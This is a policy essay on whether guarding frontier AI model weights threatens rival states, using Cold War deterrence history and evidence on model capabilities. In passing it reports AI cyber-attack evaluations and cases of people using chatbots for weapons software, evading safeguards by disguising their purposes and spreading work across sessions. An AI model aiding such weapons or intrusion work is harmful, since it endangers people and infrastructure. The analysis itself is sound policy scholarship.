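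Suppose a shortage of chips meant that B got only 20 from its copy instead of 60. If the model helps with both attack and defense, B's defense would rise to 130, enough to withstand A's offense of 120. B's offense would be 90, below A's defense of 180. A poor copy could make B safe without endangering A, although the criminals would still have a second target.

B would not know these figures. It might overestimate A's model, especially if A kept the model's abilities secret, and feel threatened when it was safe. But if both countries had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack, neither would expect the other to overrun it just because a model had changed the sum by ten. The units also don't count wealth. A model could make A much richer than B without making an attack any easier, though A could later spend some of that wealth on arms.

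### Advocates of protection also want a lead

Advocates of strong protection say that it is partly about advantage, so a rival doesn't have to guess. In 2024, Aschenbrenner compared the secrets of advanced AI to the plans for the B-21 bomber. He argued that the United States had an advantage over China and would lose it without much better security. To people who complained that security would slow the laboratories down, he replied that a country is better off working at 90 percent speed and keeping its results than working at full speed and having everything stolen. He thought even a few months' lead in superintelligence could be a decisive military advantage.

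Some of his forecasts had short deadlines that have now passed or soon will, including a warning that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. His form of argument is still common. On September 30, 2026, the congressman Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about attempts to steal their weights and about their defenses. According to Reuters's Alexandra Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, he warned that a Chinese theft could instantly wipe out the American lead, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. Alper adds that few thefts of weights are known.

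China's government could share Khanna's fear of a terrorist group with a stolen model, but it could hardly share his fear of losing the American lead, since China is the country that would catch up.

Republicans make the same connection. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) described the technology at risk as critical to American national security and economic leadership. In April 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed sanctions on Chinese companies that copy American models without permission through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He said it was critical to keep China from stealing the models' "transformative cyber capabilities" (The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*). A rival could reasonably conclude that American politicians want to protect these models partly because the models are good at hacking.

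Anthropic's paper is the most explicit about the purpose of a lead. It proposes tighter controls on chips and action against distillation. It says little about protecting weights from theft, so it is only indirect evidence about that kind of protection, but all these measures would keep a capability from China. The company hopes that the United States and its allies can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It expects AI to shape the military balance, and in its favorable scenario the American lead deters aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and strategic competition. Anthropic writes of America having "successfully defended its compute advantage". That means defending a lead over a rival, whereas Boserup and Afheldt wanted to defend a country.

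How much theft protection could add to such a lead depends on the chance of theft. The effective lead is the average time for which a leader has a capability that its rival lacks, allowing for that chance. Suppose A is 18 months ahead, the middle of Anthropic's range, and B has an even chance of stealing each new model after two months. Half of A's models then stay exclusive for 18 months and half for two, so the effective lead is 10 months. If better security cuts the chance of theft to one in ten, the effective lead rises to 16.4 months, and A gains more than six months without training a better model. Harris and Harris describe the extreme case, writing that "there is no lead for us to lose" until the laboratories are secure.

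Advocates also want the time for safety work. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a year or two would let the United States make superintelligence safe, while a lead of a month or two would force it to take enormous risks. Anthropic likewise fears that companies in a close race would release models without proper precautions. These are serious reasons, and a Chinese official who worried about badly controlled AI might accept them. But the official could not be sure that A would use its extra months for safety rather than weapons.

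Harris and Harris argue that a national superintelligence project needs an offensive counterintelligence team, operating against adversaries from the first day, because ordinary security alone cannot protect it. They say the United States should actively delay China's progress, secure its own research against theft, and then advance. They reject the idea of building a perfect fortress and developing superintelligence behind its walls. They admit that offensive operations risk escalation, but think that developing superintelligence would probably provoke retaliation anyway.

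If the study is right, the strongest protection includes harmful measures, and the objection hardly needs its other premises. But the study is a proposal, and many of its passages are blacked out. The guards, signed code and data caps in the SL5 draft don't depend on sabotaging anyone. A government could adopt them without the offensive operations, although a rival might have trouble confirming that it had left those out.

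### How good are the replies?

A's protection of its model can make B less safe even if A is entirely within its rights, because the security dilemma doesn't depend on who owns what. Germany had no claim to the British navy, but British ships could still cut off German trade. A defender of strong protection could correctly say that B has no right to A's model, since a company paid for the chips, the data and the researchers, and a foreign intelligence service has no claim to the result. That is a good reply to anyone who concludes that A should leave its weights unguarded. If fear gave a state a claim to its neighbor's technology, any government could demand anything by declaring itself afraid.

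A more serious problem for the critic is that the objection seems to condemn guarding any factory or university. Steelworks, engineering schools and power stations all add to a country's military strength, yet people don't usually consider a fence around a steelworks a provocation. The critic can answer that the size and speed of the contribution matter. In the example, B stays safe if the contribution adds less than 50 to A's offense. Converting a tractor factory to make tanks takes a long time, and B can watch it happen. B can also build its own factory and read most of what a university publishes.

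The comparison with a factory also fits badly with what many advocates say. Arnold argues that laboratories working toward the most advanced AI are less like pharmaceutical companies than like privately owned nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories. He uses this comparison to justify military-grade security, but it would equally justify a rival's alarm. An advocate who tells Congress that a model is as dangerous as a bioweapon will have trouble persuading Beijing that it is as harmless as a steelworks. Arnold would apply the strictest rules only to the highest-risk models and leave most AI development unregulated. The objection applies to roughly the same models, and gives B no reason to worry about security around an ordinary customer-service model.

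Another possible reply is that a state with an offense of 120 hasn't attacked anyone and may never want to. This reply is stronger for AI than for tanks. A government has few peaceful reasons to buy an invasion force, but a company would train a frontier model even if armies didn't exist, because customers pay for it. Having the model is therefore weak evidence of either hostile or peaceful plans. A peaceful state and an aggressive one would both train the model and guard it, so B learns little about A's intentions by watching. Boserup's criterion depends on what A could do, and by that measure B is exposed as soon as A can use the model.

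Some advocates answer that it matters who the owner is. Harris and Harris expect an American project to have checks and balances, and they fear that a Chinese one would put superintelligence under the control of a single man. Many people in other countries may agree and prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. But the argument would do little to reassure the Chinese government, since that government is the danger it describes. Arnold worries that if China got there first it could have a "strategic monopoly on global power". An official in Beijing could have the same worry about Washington. Even an official who trusted the present American administration would have to consider the next one.

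The most persuasive reply is that theft endangers both sides. If the model helps only with attack, the example fully supports this, because a stolen copy leaves B as exposed as before and exposes A too. The risk of theft by criminals and terrorists strengthens the reply, whatever the model does. Aschenbrenner also feared that a theft just as AI began to automate AI research would start a race between the two countries, with neither willing to stop for safety, and B has as much reason as A to fear that outcome.

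This reply works best against the idea that theft would be good for the world. It shows that A's protection can serve B's interests in some respects, but not that B is safe while the protection lasts. If the model is valuable for defense, B may still prefer to have a copy and accept the risks. How each government judges that choice will depend on how dangerous it thinks the model would be in other hands, and the two have little reason to agree.

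### Three things "purely defensive" can mean

People who call the protection of weights purely defensive may be making any of three claims:

- The protective measures are not aggressive.
- The posture as a whole, including the model, does not threaten the rival.
- Protection leaves the balance of power unaffected.

The claim about the measures holds even if the objection is correct, because vetting staff, shielding a building and slowing down its outgoing data attack nobody. The claim would be false only for a program with offensive operations built in, like the one Harris and Harris propose.

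The claim about the balance of power is the easiest to refute. A critic needs to show only that a rival would sometimes steal the weights if they were less well guarded, and that a copy would be worth having. An economic benefit is enough, even if the rival's safety isn't at stake. Khanna's warning makes sense only if the American lead depends partly on protection. A lock changes the balance compared with a future without it, in which B would have caught up. Security planners have to make this comparison, because preventing that future is the reason for installing the lock. An advocate might answer that the lock merely preserves the existing balance, but that is true only if one compares the day before A installs it with the day after.

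The claim about the posture is true in some cases and false in others. In the example, state A takes no offensive measure to protect its model but can still overrun its neighbor, B, so harmless measures can't guarantee a harmless posture. This happens only if the model adds more to A's offense than B's spare defensive strength and its own models can absorb. Protecting the model is responsible for the threat only if a copy would have helped B defend itself, or if A would not have dared to build the model without protection. If A's model is only slightly better than B's, it may be very valuable commercially without making A a threat. But if A alone can break into its rival's military networks and repair its own, it threatens B even if it protects the model by entirely peaceful means.

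## How far are frontier models instruments of military and economic advantage?

Companies train frontier models mainly for ordinary customers, so a rival government has to estimate how much of a model's ability its owner could use in a conflict, and how soon.

### Telling civilian from military use

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identified two properties that make a dual-use technology hard to monitor. One is low distinguishability, by which they mean that outsiders need a lot of information to tell civilian uses from military ones. The other is high integration, meaning that a country uses the technology widely and deeply in both its economy and its armed forces. Inspectors checking such a technology are likely to see military secrets, so the country has good reason to keep them out.

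Large general-purpose models have both properties, according to Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, which he wrote while working at OpenAI. He thinks a government has to find out whether another state's system is military at all before it can ask Jervis's question, whether the system is offensive or defensive. It makes little sense to call a warehouse full of chips offensive, but it may be possible to find out whether an army is using them. Hickey follows a model through four stages, which overlap in practice:

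| Stage | What an outsider would examine | How easily it shows whether the purpose is civilian or military |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data, algorithms and computing power | Hardly at all for algorithms, poorly for data, a little better for computing power |
| Capabilities | What the trained model can do | Less easily as models become more general and learn more about sensitive fields |
| Use | The software and equipment around the model | Well for military hardware, moderately for software |
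| Deployment | Who runs the model, and under what rules | Better if armies and companies use different models, worse if civilian advances carry over to armies |

Computing power is the most promising input because it leaves physical traces. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a large data center gives off heat that sensors can detect. But the same chips can run climate models or simulations for military planners.

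An outsider can learn more from military hardware than from a general AI model because the hardware is specialized. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defense system. He says Vladimir Putin supported an American plan in 2009 to place it in the Black Sea because it could stop shorter-range missiles like Iran's but would do little against Russia's. A general model that predicts the path of a medium-range missile might also predict that of a long-range one, although the interceptor would still need new hardware.

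General models are also cheap to adapt for military use. Most of the data and expense go into the first phase of training, which gives a model broad knowledge. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset, costs far less. An army could take a civilian object-recognition model and pay only to fine-tune it on satellite images to spot missiles on the move.

A military adapting a civilian model would still have to test the result, connect it to older equipment and retrain its staff. Hickey sums up these obstacles in a conversion rate, the percentage improvement in military capability divided by the percentage improvement in civilian capability. If a 20 percent improvement in civilian models raised military capability by 2 percent, the rate would be 0.1. At a rate near 1, military capability would improve by about the same percentage as civilian capability.

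In July 2024 Hickey judged the rate low, because models were too unreliable for most military work and armies had barely begun to use them. He didn't measure it, and a single number could hardly cover hacking, drones and logistics. Evidence since then suggests the rate has risen, but much more for some kinds of military work than for others.

### Hacking

A model that can repair a customer's code needs very little change to be useful for hacking, and hacking requires no factory or ammunition.

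Some of the best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which it published in April 2026, describes a simulated attack with 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. The institute estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

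A month later, the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This version completed the same simulated corporate attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, centered on industrial control technology, in three of ten attempts; the earlier version had never completed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in three of ten attempts, so by May two competing companies had models that could do it.

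These networks were easy targets. The testers gave the models access to the networks and told them to attack. Nobody was defending the networks, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones, which is mostly what a government worried about its military networks needs to know.

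OpenAI has gone further in its claims about its own model. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, the company rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating. A model qualifies in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human help.
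- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI based the rating partly on tests led by human experts. Astra found and combined unknown flaws in a hardened browser, which let it run commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a single file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI also tested Astra on 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Researchers had disclosed these flaws only between June and August 2026, so Astra was less likely to have seen them in training. During that test, Astra found and exploited two more flaws that were previously unknown.

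This is much stronger evidence than a simulation without defenders, because the targets were real software that skilled people had tried to secure. It is still a company's assessment of its own product, but OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, so the rating was not just advertising. The published examples are tests on a browser and an operating system, however, and a military network also has people monitoring it.

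The same ability can protect software. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small number of organizations access to Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public. One was Mozilla, which makes Firefox. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an early version of the model found 271 vulnerabilities that the company fixed in Firefox 150. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, but no human team could have found so many so fast. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, thinks that the number of flaws is finite and that defenders can now find them all.

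If Holley is right, each fix makes a model less useful for attacking Firefox. Rivals also get some of the benefit. Anyone can download Firefox, so a Chinese ministry that uses it gets the 271 fixes without having Mythos. In the earlier example, B's defense also gains part of what the model adds to A's.

But B gets no help with software that only B uses. B also depends on whoever finds a flaw deciding to report it. Mozilla used its list of 271 flaws to repair a browser, but an intelligence service with the same list could have kept it secret and used it to break into computers. A state with the model could also repair its own systems first and leave everyone else's vulnerable for a while.

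Exclusive possession of a given capability doesn't last long. The AI Security Institute estimates that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Anyone may therefore be able to download a model with today's best hacking abilities within a year. By then, though, the leading companies will probably have better models, and a state that always has the better model can keep finding flaws that others have missed.

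Until a rival catches up, the owner's restrictions are an important obstacle. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These restrictions would do little to stop someone with a stolen copy.

For hacking, the objection's factual premise is well supported. A frontier model's owner can use it for attacks almost as soon as training ends, and can also use it for defense. A rival loses most by not having a copy when a model helps with both. No one has publicly proven that any model can defeat a well-defended state network. A rival has good reason to worry, but it can't conclude from these tests that it is already exposed.

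### Weapons and targeting

Weapons have to work in the physical world, so a model can do less of the job. The most detailed public record of people trying to use a model for weapons work is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes six cases involving Claude, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, the users were developing software or technical plans for weapons, and in the other two they were buying equipment or collecting intelligence.

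One of the Chinese users built about 16 software modules for jamming enemy radar and suppressing air defenses. The software ranked targets and assigned jamming aircraft to them over multi-day campaigns. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, air bases and Patriot missile batteries. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences.

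The group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and longer-range missiles. It used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, with one writing code, another reviewing it and a third doing research. The group test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. In Russia, a small freelance team built software for a swarm of explosive drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards.

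None of these users needed to steal weights. They used accounts, disguised their purposes and spread the work over many sessions, so even SL5 protection would not have stopped them. But because the model ran on Anthropic's systems, the company could block many of their requests and eventually close the accounts. The Yemeni group had prepared for losing access by building a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

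The cases show that people working on weapons find frontier models useful, but they don't show how much difference the models made. The users already had expertise and hardware, and Anthropic has no evidence that the Yemeni group fielded a working weapon. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, and it has a commercial interest in showing that companies should control access to their models. But nobody in the six cases used Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, so the cases may understate what a state could do with those.

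Anthropic tested some of the same skills directly in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Each model had to write software that would steer a simulated drone into a vehicle, using a camera but no satellite navigation. The model could study each flight and improve its code before the next one. Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly colored car on 80 percent of launches and a moving one on 47 percent. When the moving car was drab and hard to see among roadside objects, Opus 5 hit it on only 8 percent of launches and the other models never did. Across all nine settings, Opus 5 hit the vehicle on 20 percent of 540 launches, while Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, hit it on 1.6 percent.

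The gap was smaller on an easier task, dropping a simulated payload on a stationary target. Kimi K3 got within five meters on 83 percent of flights, while the best models almost always did. A rival without access to the leading models would therefore be behind but could still do some of the work.

Models may save even more labor in intelligence work. Anthropic gave them invented social media posts and asked which accounts belonged to the same person. A typical set would take a human analyst about two and a half hours just to read, while Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. In another test, its guesses of where outdoor photographs were taken had a median error of 37 kilometers. The strongest players of a geography game had a median error of 151 kilometers, but they saw different images, so the comparison is rough.

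The drone tests took place only in simulation, and Anthropic did not measure how much a model would help a real weapons team. It regards the results as a minimum because a real team would have the internet, human engineers and actual test flights. That is plausible for the software, but the team would still need explosives, motors, cameras and a test site, and Anthropic agrees that shortages of these will often hold people back.

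The US military uses frontier models. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later quarreled with Anthropic because the company wanted to rule out mass surveillance and weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision. In Scientific American, the researcher Peter Asaro pointed to a gray area between ordinary analysis and autonomous weapons. The Israeli military has reportedly used AI systems called Lavender and Gospel to produce very long lists of targets, which a human operator approves before a strike. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons might not cover such a system, even though the AI does most of the targeting.

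A foreign government has little reason to find the contracts reassuring. Hickey hoped that separate civilian and military models would make their purposes easier to tell apart, but the Pentagon is buying from the companies that sell to the public. The Pentagon has also tried to change the terms by which those companies limit military use.

Outside hacking, frontier models already help with military work, mainly by doing the jobs of scarce engineers and analysts. This help matters more to a small group with few of either than to a major power, which can hire engineers and run its own models, as the Chinese user with the Taiwan scenario did alongside Claude. The public evidence doesn't show that withholding the weights of today's best model from a major power leaves it unable to defend itself. Withholding the weights would matter more if models began to invent new weapons or find new ways to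 detect submarines. Anthropic thinks this could happen but has not shown it.

### How Washington treats frontier models

American policy also shows how valuable and dangerous the US government believes its companies' models to be, though it can't prove what the models do. A rival will take that belief into account.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that encourages, but doesn't require, developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models. The order also expressly rules out a mandatory licensing system, according to the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The US government would probably control a new kind of missile more strictly than it controls these models.

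Other parts of the order treat the models more like strategic assets. The order required federal agencies to develop classified tests of cyber ability by August 1 and gave a central role in this work to the head of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects American military networks. The tests determine which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Mayer Brown (2026) summarizes the administration's broader policy as protecting American intellectual property from adversaries while developing advanced AI capabilities.

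The order shows that Washington sorts models by how well they hack, but foreign governments can't see the results. The secrecy is understandable, since publishing a model's best attacks would help criminals. But it also leaves a rival guessing how well the models can hack, which is the ability that would worry it most.

Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by turning both off for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The controls also covered "deemed exports", the export-law term for releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States.

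The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic had added more safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). In a statement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

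Judging by this episode, Washington seems to regard the models as commercial products that could become dangerous in the wrong hands, and it reserves the right to decide who can use them. It would not have cut off every foreigner, including citizens of its allies, if it thought of the models as ordinary software, nor would it have let them go back on sale within three weeks if it thought of them mainly as weapons.

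The ability to cut off foreign access should worry a rival even if the models turn out to be less powerful than American officials think. The controls applied to using the models, so a foreign company could lose access even if nobody had tried to steal the weights. Strong theft protection makes a cutoff more effective, because a customer who has lost access can't fall back on a stolen copy.

### Possession and adoption

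Many scholars doubt that a country's power depends mainly on having the best model. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it throughout their economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in important fields such as chemistry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to America's broader base of mechanical engineers, who put new machine tools and manufacturing methods to use in many industries.

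The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organizations and laws change slowly even when technology changes quickly. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came only after they redesigned buildings and working methods around electric power, which took about 40 years.

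The evidence from businesses so far fits this view better than it fits predictions of a sudden leap. Hickey cites research suggesting that applications built on these models could help with around half the tasks in the economy. Many firms now use AI, but the measured effects on their profits and finished products are still modest. A programmer who writes code twice as fast doesn't double a company's sales if testing, approval and finding customers take as long as before.

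If Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor are right, protecting the weights keeps less from a rival than the objection assumes. B's factories and hospitals need people who know how to use a model, and B can't get them by stealing a better one. B may also get most of the benefit from a model six months older. A customer in a permitted country can use an American model over the internet without having its weights. Anthropic doesn't permit use from China, but Chinese firms have their own capable models.

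The argument is weaker for hacking, where a few people can adopt a model without reorganizing anything. Anthropic traced several break-ins to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took login data from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Like these attackers, an intelligence service wouldn't need new factories or a national training program to use a model this way.

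Most military work falls in between. An army can try out a targeting program quickly, but commanders have to learn when to trust it, and soldiers need equipment that works with it. Ding's argument also covers long-term military power, since a richer country can eventually buy more weapons. Hickey returns to electricity, which gave warships greater speed and better communications once navies learned to build it in. A rival would have years to see that kind of advantage coming.

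The economic advantage may eventually be the largest, but it depends least on who has the weights of a particular model. Theft could badly hurt the company that paid for the training and save a foreign competitor a great deal of money. For a whole country, though, a few months of exclusive possession probably matter much less than years of practice in using models well. The exception would be a model that could do most of the research needed to build its successors, because a laboratory could use it without waiting for the rest of the economy to adapt.

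## What happened when states defended capabilities that rivals feared?

Tests of frontier models show what an owner could do with one, but not how a rival will react when the owner protects it. States have previously protected capabilities that their rivals feared. The best-known case is nuclear missiles, where strategists argued that the rival should welcome the protection.

### Hardened silos and submarines

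In the 1950s the United States relied mainly on bombers to deliver its nuclear weapons, and a surprise attack could have destroyed many of them on the ground. Most commentators weren't worried, because they thought a handful of hydrogen bombs would deter anyone. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that only weapons that survive an attack can deter it. One journalist had claimed that even if the Soviet Union had 10,000 missiles and the United States had only ten bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood in strong shelters at ten separate bases, the chance that even one would survive was about one in a million.

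He compared two countries with powerful but exposed weapons to gunfighters in a Western, each of whom can hope to survive only by shooting first. If both countries can still hit back after an attack, neither has much to gain from striking first, and both have time to check whether an alarm is false.

Some weapons could make war more likely. When the United States was about to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, within easy reach of Soviet forces, Wohlstetter warned that they might not survive a Soviet attack but could be very effective in a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. Moscow might therefore take them as a sign that the United States planned to strike first. The United States put Jupiters in Turkey anyway. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained about them during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove them as part of the settlement.

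The economist Thomas Schelling sorted weapons along the same lines. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, describes a missile that is too inaccurate to destroy the enemy's weapons but can devastate its cities, and is hidden too well for the enemy to destroy. Its owner would gain nothing by firing first and lose nothing by waiting. At the other extreme is a weapon that could destroy enemy missiles but would not survive an attack itself. Schelling thought most weapons probably fell somewhere in between.

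By this logic, a weapon that can only kill civilians is more reassuring than one that can destroy missiles, which is an odd moral ranking. Schelling's 1960 essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* likens the result to an exchange of hostages. He saw why missile submarines might seem "stable", since they were hard to destroy and their missiles might be less accurate than those on land. But an enemy could also suspect them of approaching its coast for a surprise attack. Spending more on safer missiles would calm the Soviet Union only if its leaders understood the purpose.

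The United States and the Soviet Union both put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and by about 1970 neither could expect to escape retaliation. No nuclear war followed, though there is no way to test whether the silos were the reason. The arms race continued despite this protection. Foreign Policy in Focus' *The Arms Race Was Fed by More Than Just the Need* summarizes the analyst Ivan Oelrich's explanation that once missiles were accurate enough to hit other missiles, every new missile on one side gave the other a new target, so both wanted more.

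American planners also wanted protected missiles for more than retaliation. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959) recommended more hardened missiles both to deter a general war and to fight one. Hardening missiles can stabilize a balance between equal forces, but it can also help a much stronger side plan to win. According to *Strategy, Arms Control, & Systems Deployment*, a 1967 analysis, the United States by then had several times as many strategic missiles as the Soviet Union and protected them better. It could therefore plan to attack Soviet forces early in a war while holding back a safe reserve for bargaining.

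Silos are a better guide to sabotage protection than to theft protection, because their concrete was there to stop an attacker from disabling the missile, not from stealing it. The reassuring argument about silos therefore doesn't automatically apply to measures that keep a rival from copying a model. A missile also sits idle until its owner fires it, whereas the owner can use a guarded model every day.

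### Missile defense

A missile defense system looks even more defensive than a silo. In 1967, American leaders urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits on such systems. He objected that defense was moral and that offensive weapons were the real problem. The Soviet Union was already building a missile defense system around Moscow.

That September, the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced Sentinel, a light system of nuclear-armed interceptors meant to protect American cities from the few missiles China might soon have. In March 1969 President Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which used much of the same equipment but gave priority to missile silos. Protests by people who lived near the planned city sites gave him a domestic reason for the change. He also argued that even a heavy defense of the cities could not prevent catastrophic losses in an all-out Soviet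 attack, and that it might look to Moscow like preparation for an American first strike.

A made-up example shows why it matters what the interceptors protect. A and B each have 1,000 missiles in silos. Whoever attacks first fires one missile at each enemy silo, and nine out of ten missiles that arrive destroy their targets. The other side then fires all its remaining missiles at the attacker's cities. Suppose A builds a shield that can stop 100 missiles.

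| What A's shield covers | If A attacks first, B's missiles that reach A's cities | If B attacks first, A's missiles that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Cities | 0 | 100 |
| Silos | 100 | 190 |

The city shield would hardly help A against an all-out attack on its cities, because 900 of B's 1,000 missiles would get through. It would work only if A had already destroyed most of those missiles, so B has reason to see it as part of a plan to attack. The silo shield would not weaken B's ability to retaliate, and it would give B less reason to attack first. B could restore its threat to A's cities by building 100 more missiles, but A might then build more interceptors.

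After President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles, the political scientist Charles Glaser distinguished defending missile silos from defending cities in *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984). Defending silos strengthens a country's ability to retaliate without weakening its rival's, while defending cities weakens the rival's, increasingly so as the defense improves. Glaser also argued that two countries with nearly perfect city defenses might be less safe than two with none. If each has thousands of warheads that can get through, a few more make little difference. But if almost none can get through, a small technical advance by one side could suddenly expose the other, so both would race to make such an advance and suspect the other of being ahead.

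Wohlstetter had already pointed out that such a shield could help a country coerce others. A country with a leakproof defense could credibly threaten massive retaliation over even a minor dispute, because it would have nothing to fear in return. But he still wanted cities defended, because he thought defenses and counterattacks together might make the difference between 50 million and 120 million survivors if war came by accident. That gives a government a strong reason to build a shield, whatever its rival thinks.

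The two governments nevertheless agreed to leave most of their cities exposed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide defenses. It allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States chose to defend missile silos in North Dakota and closed the site within months of completing it.

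According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 critique, Schelling's work arguably provided the intellectual basis for the treaty, but the United States kept pursuing coercion as well as stability. Its leaders rarely liked depending on Soviet restraint. *Understanding Schellings Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) treats McNamara's years as a brief exception.

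The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, but it didn't stop either country from adding warheads. Although the missile defense the treaty allowed around Moscow was too small to trouble the United States, it alarmed Britain, which had far fewer missiles. The British government spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a program to get its warheads past the interceptors.

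Whether securing a model's weights resembles shielding a city from missiles depends on what the model can do. If it could repair nearly every security hole in country A's computer networks, country B could no longer threaten to answer a cyberattack with one of its own. A might then attack B's networks more freely, even though it had used the model only to fix its own. But a limit on how well a country repairs its software would have been much harder to write than the ABM Treaty's limits on sites, launchers and large radars, all of which satellites could see.

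### Japan's shield and America's spear

After the Second World War, Japan adopted a constitution that renounces war. Its armed forces concentrated on defending the country and nearby seas, while American forces provided long-range striking power, an arrangement Japanese officials described as a shield and a spear. In the late 1990s, the two allies gave Japan a larger supporting role and prepared for joint research on theater missile defense, which shoots down short- and medium-range missiles. Japan had an obvious defensive motive, since North Korea had fired a missile over it in August 1998.

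Many Chinese analysts were still alarmed by the apparently harmless system, and Christensen (1999) explained why in *China, the U.S.-Japan Alliance, and the Security Dilemma In East Asia*. China claims Taiwan and threatens to use force if the island formally separates. A missile defense that covered Taiwan would make that threat less effective, even if it could never hit anything in China. Chinese analysts also expected each new defensive role to weaken Japan's habit of restraint and make a larger military buildup easier.

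The full article, reprinted in a book edited by Ikenberry and Mastanduno, reports that Chinese analysts feared that Japan could become a great military power, comparable to Britain or France, within 25 years. They pointed to its advanced fighters and submarine-hunting aircraft, its stockpile of reprocessed nuclear fuel and its lead in dual-use technology. They feared American power much more than Japanese power at the time, but trusted Japan less, partly because of its brutal occupation of China and its reluctance to apologize for it.

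Some Chinese writers put their suspicion of the alliance more bluntly. *Containment by Stealth*, a paper on Chinese views, describes the revised alliance as "at best searching for targets and at worst aiming at China". In *China and the U.S.–Japan and U.S.–Korea Alliances*, Chu (1999), who worked at a research institute in Beijing, calls the American alliances a major concern of Chinese policy.

The division of labor between Japanese and American forces is the closest parallel to protecting model weights. A Japanese ship that clears mines or hunts submarines cannot bombard China, but it could open the way for an American aircraft carrier that can. The guards and data caps around a model are also harmless by themselves, but China could still object to them because of what they protect.

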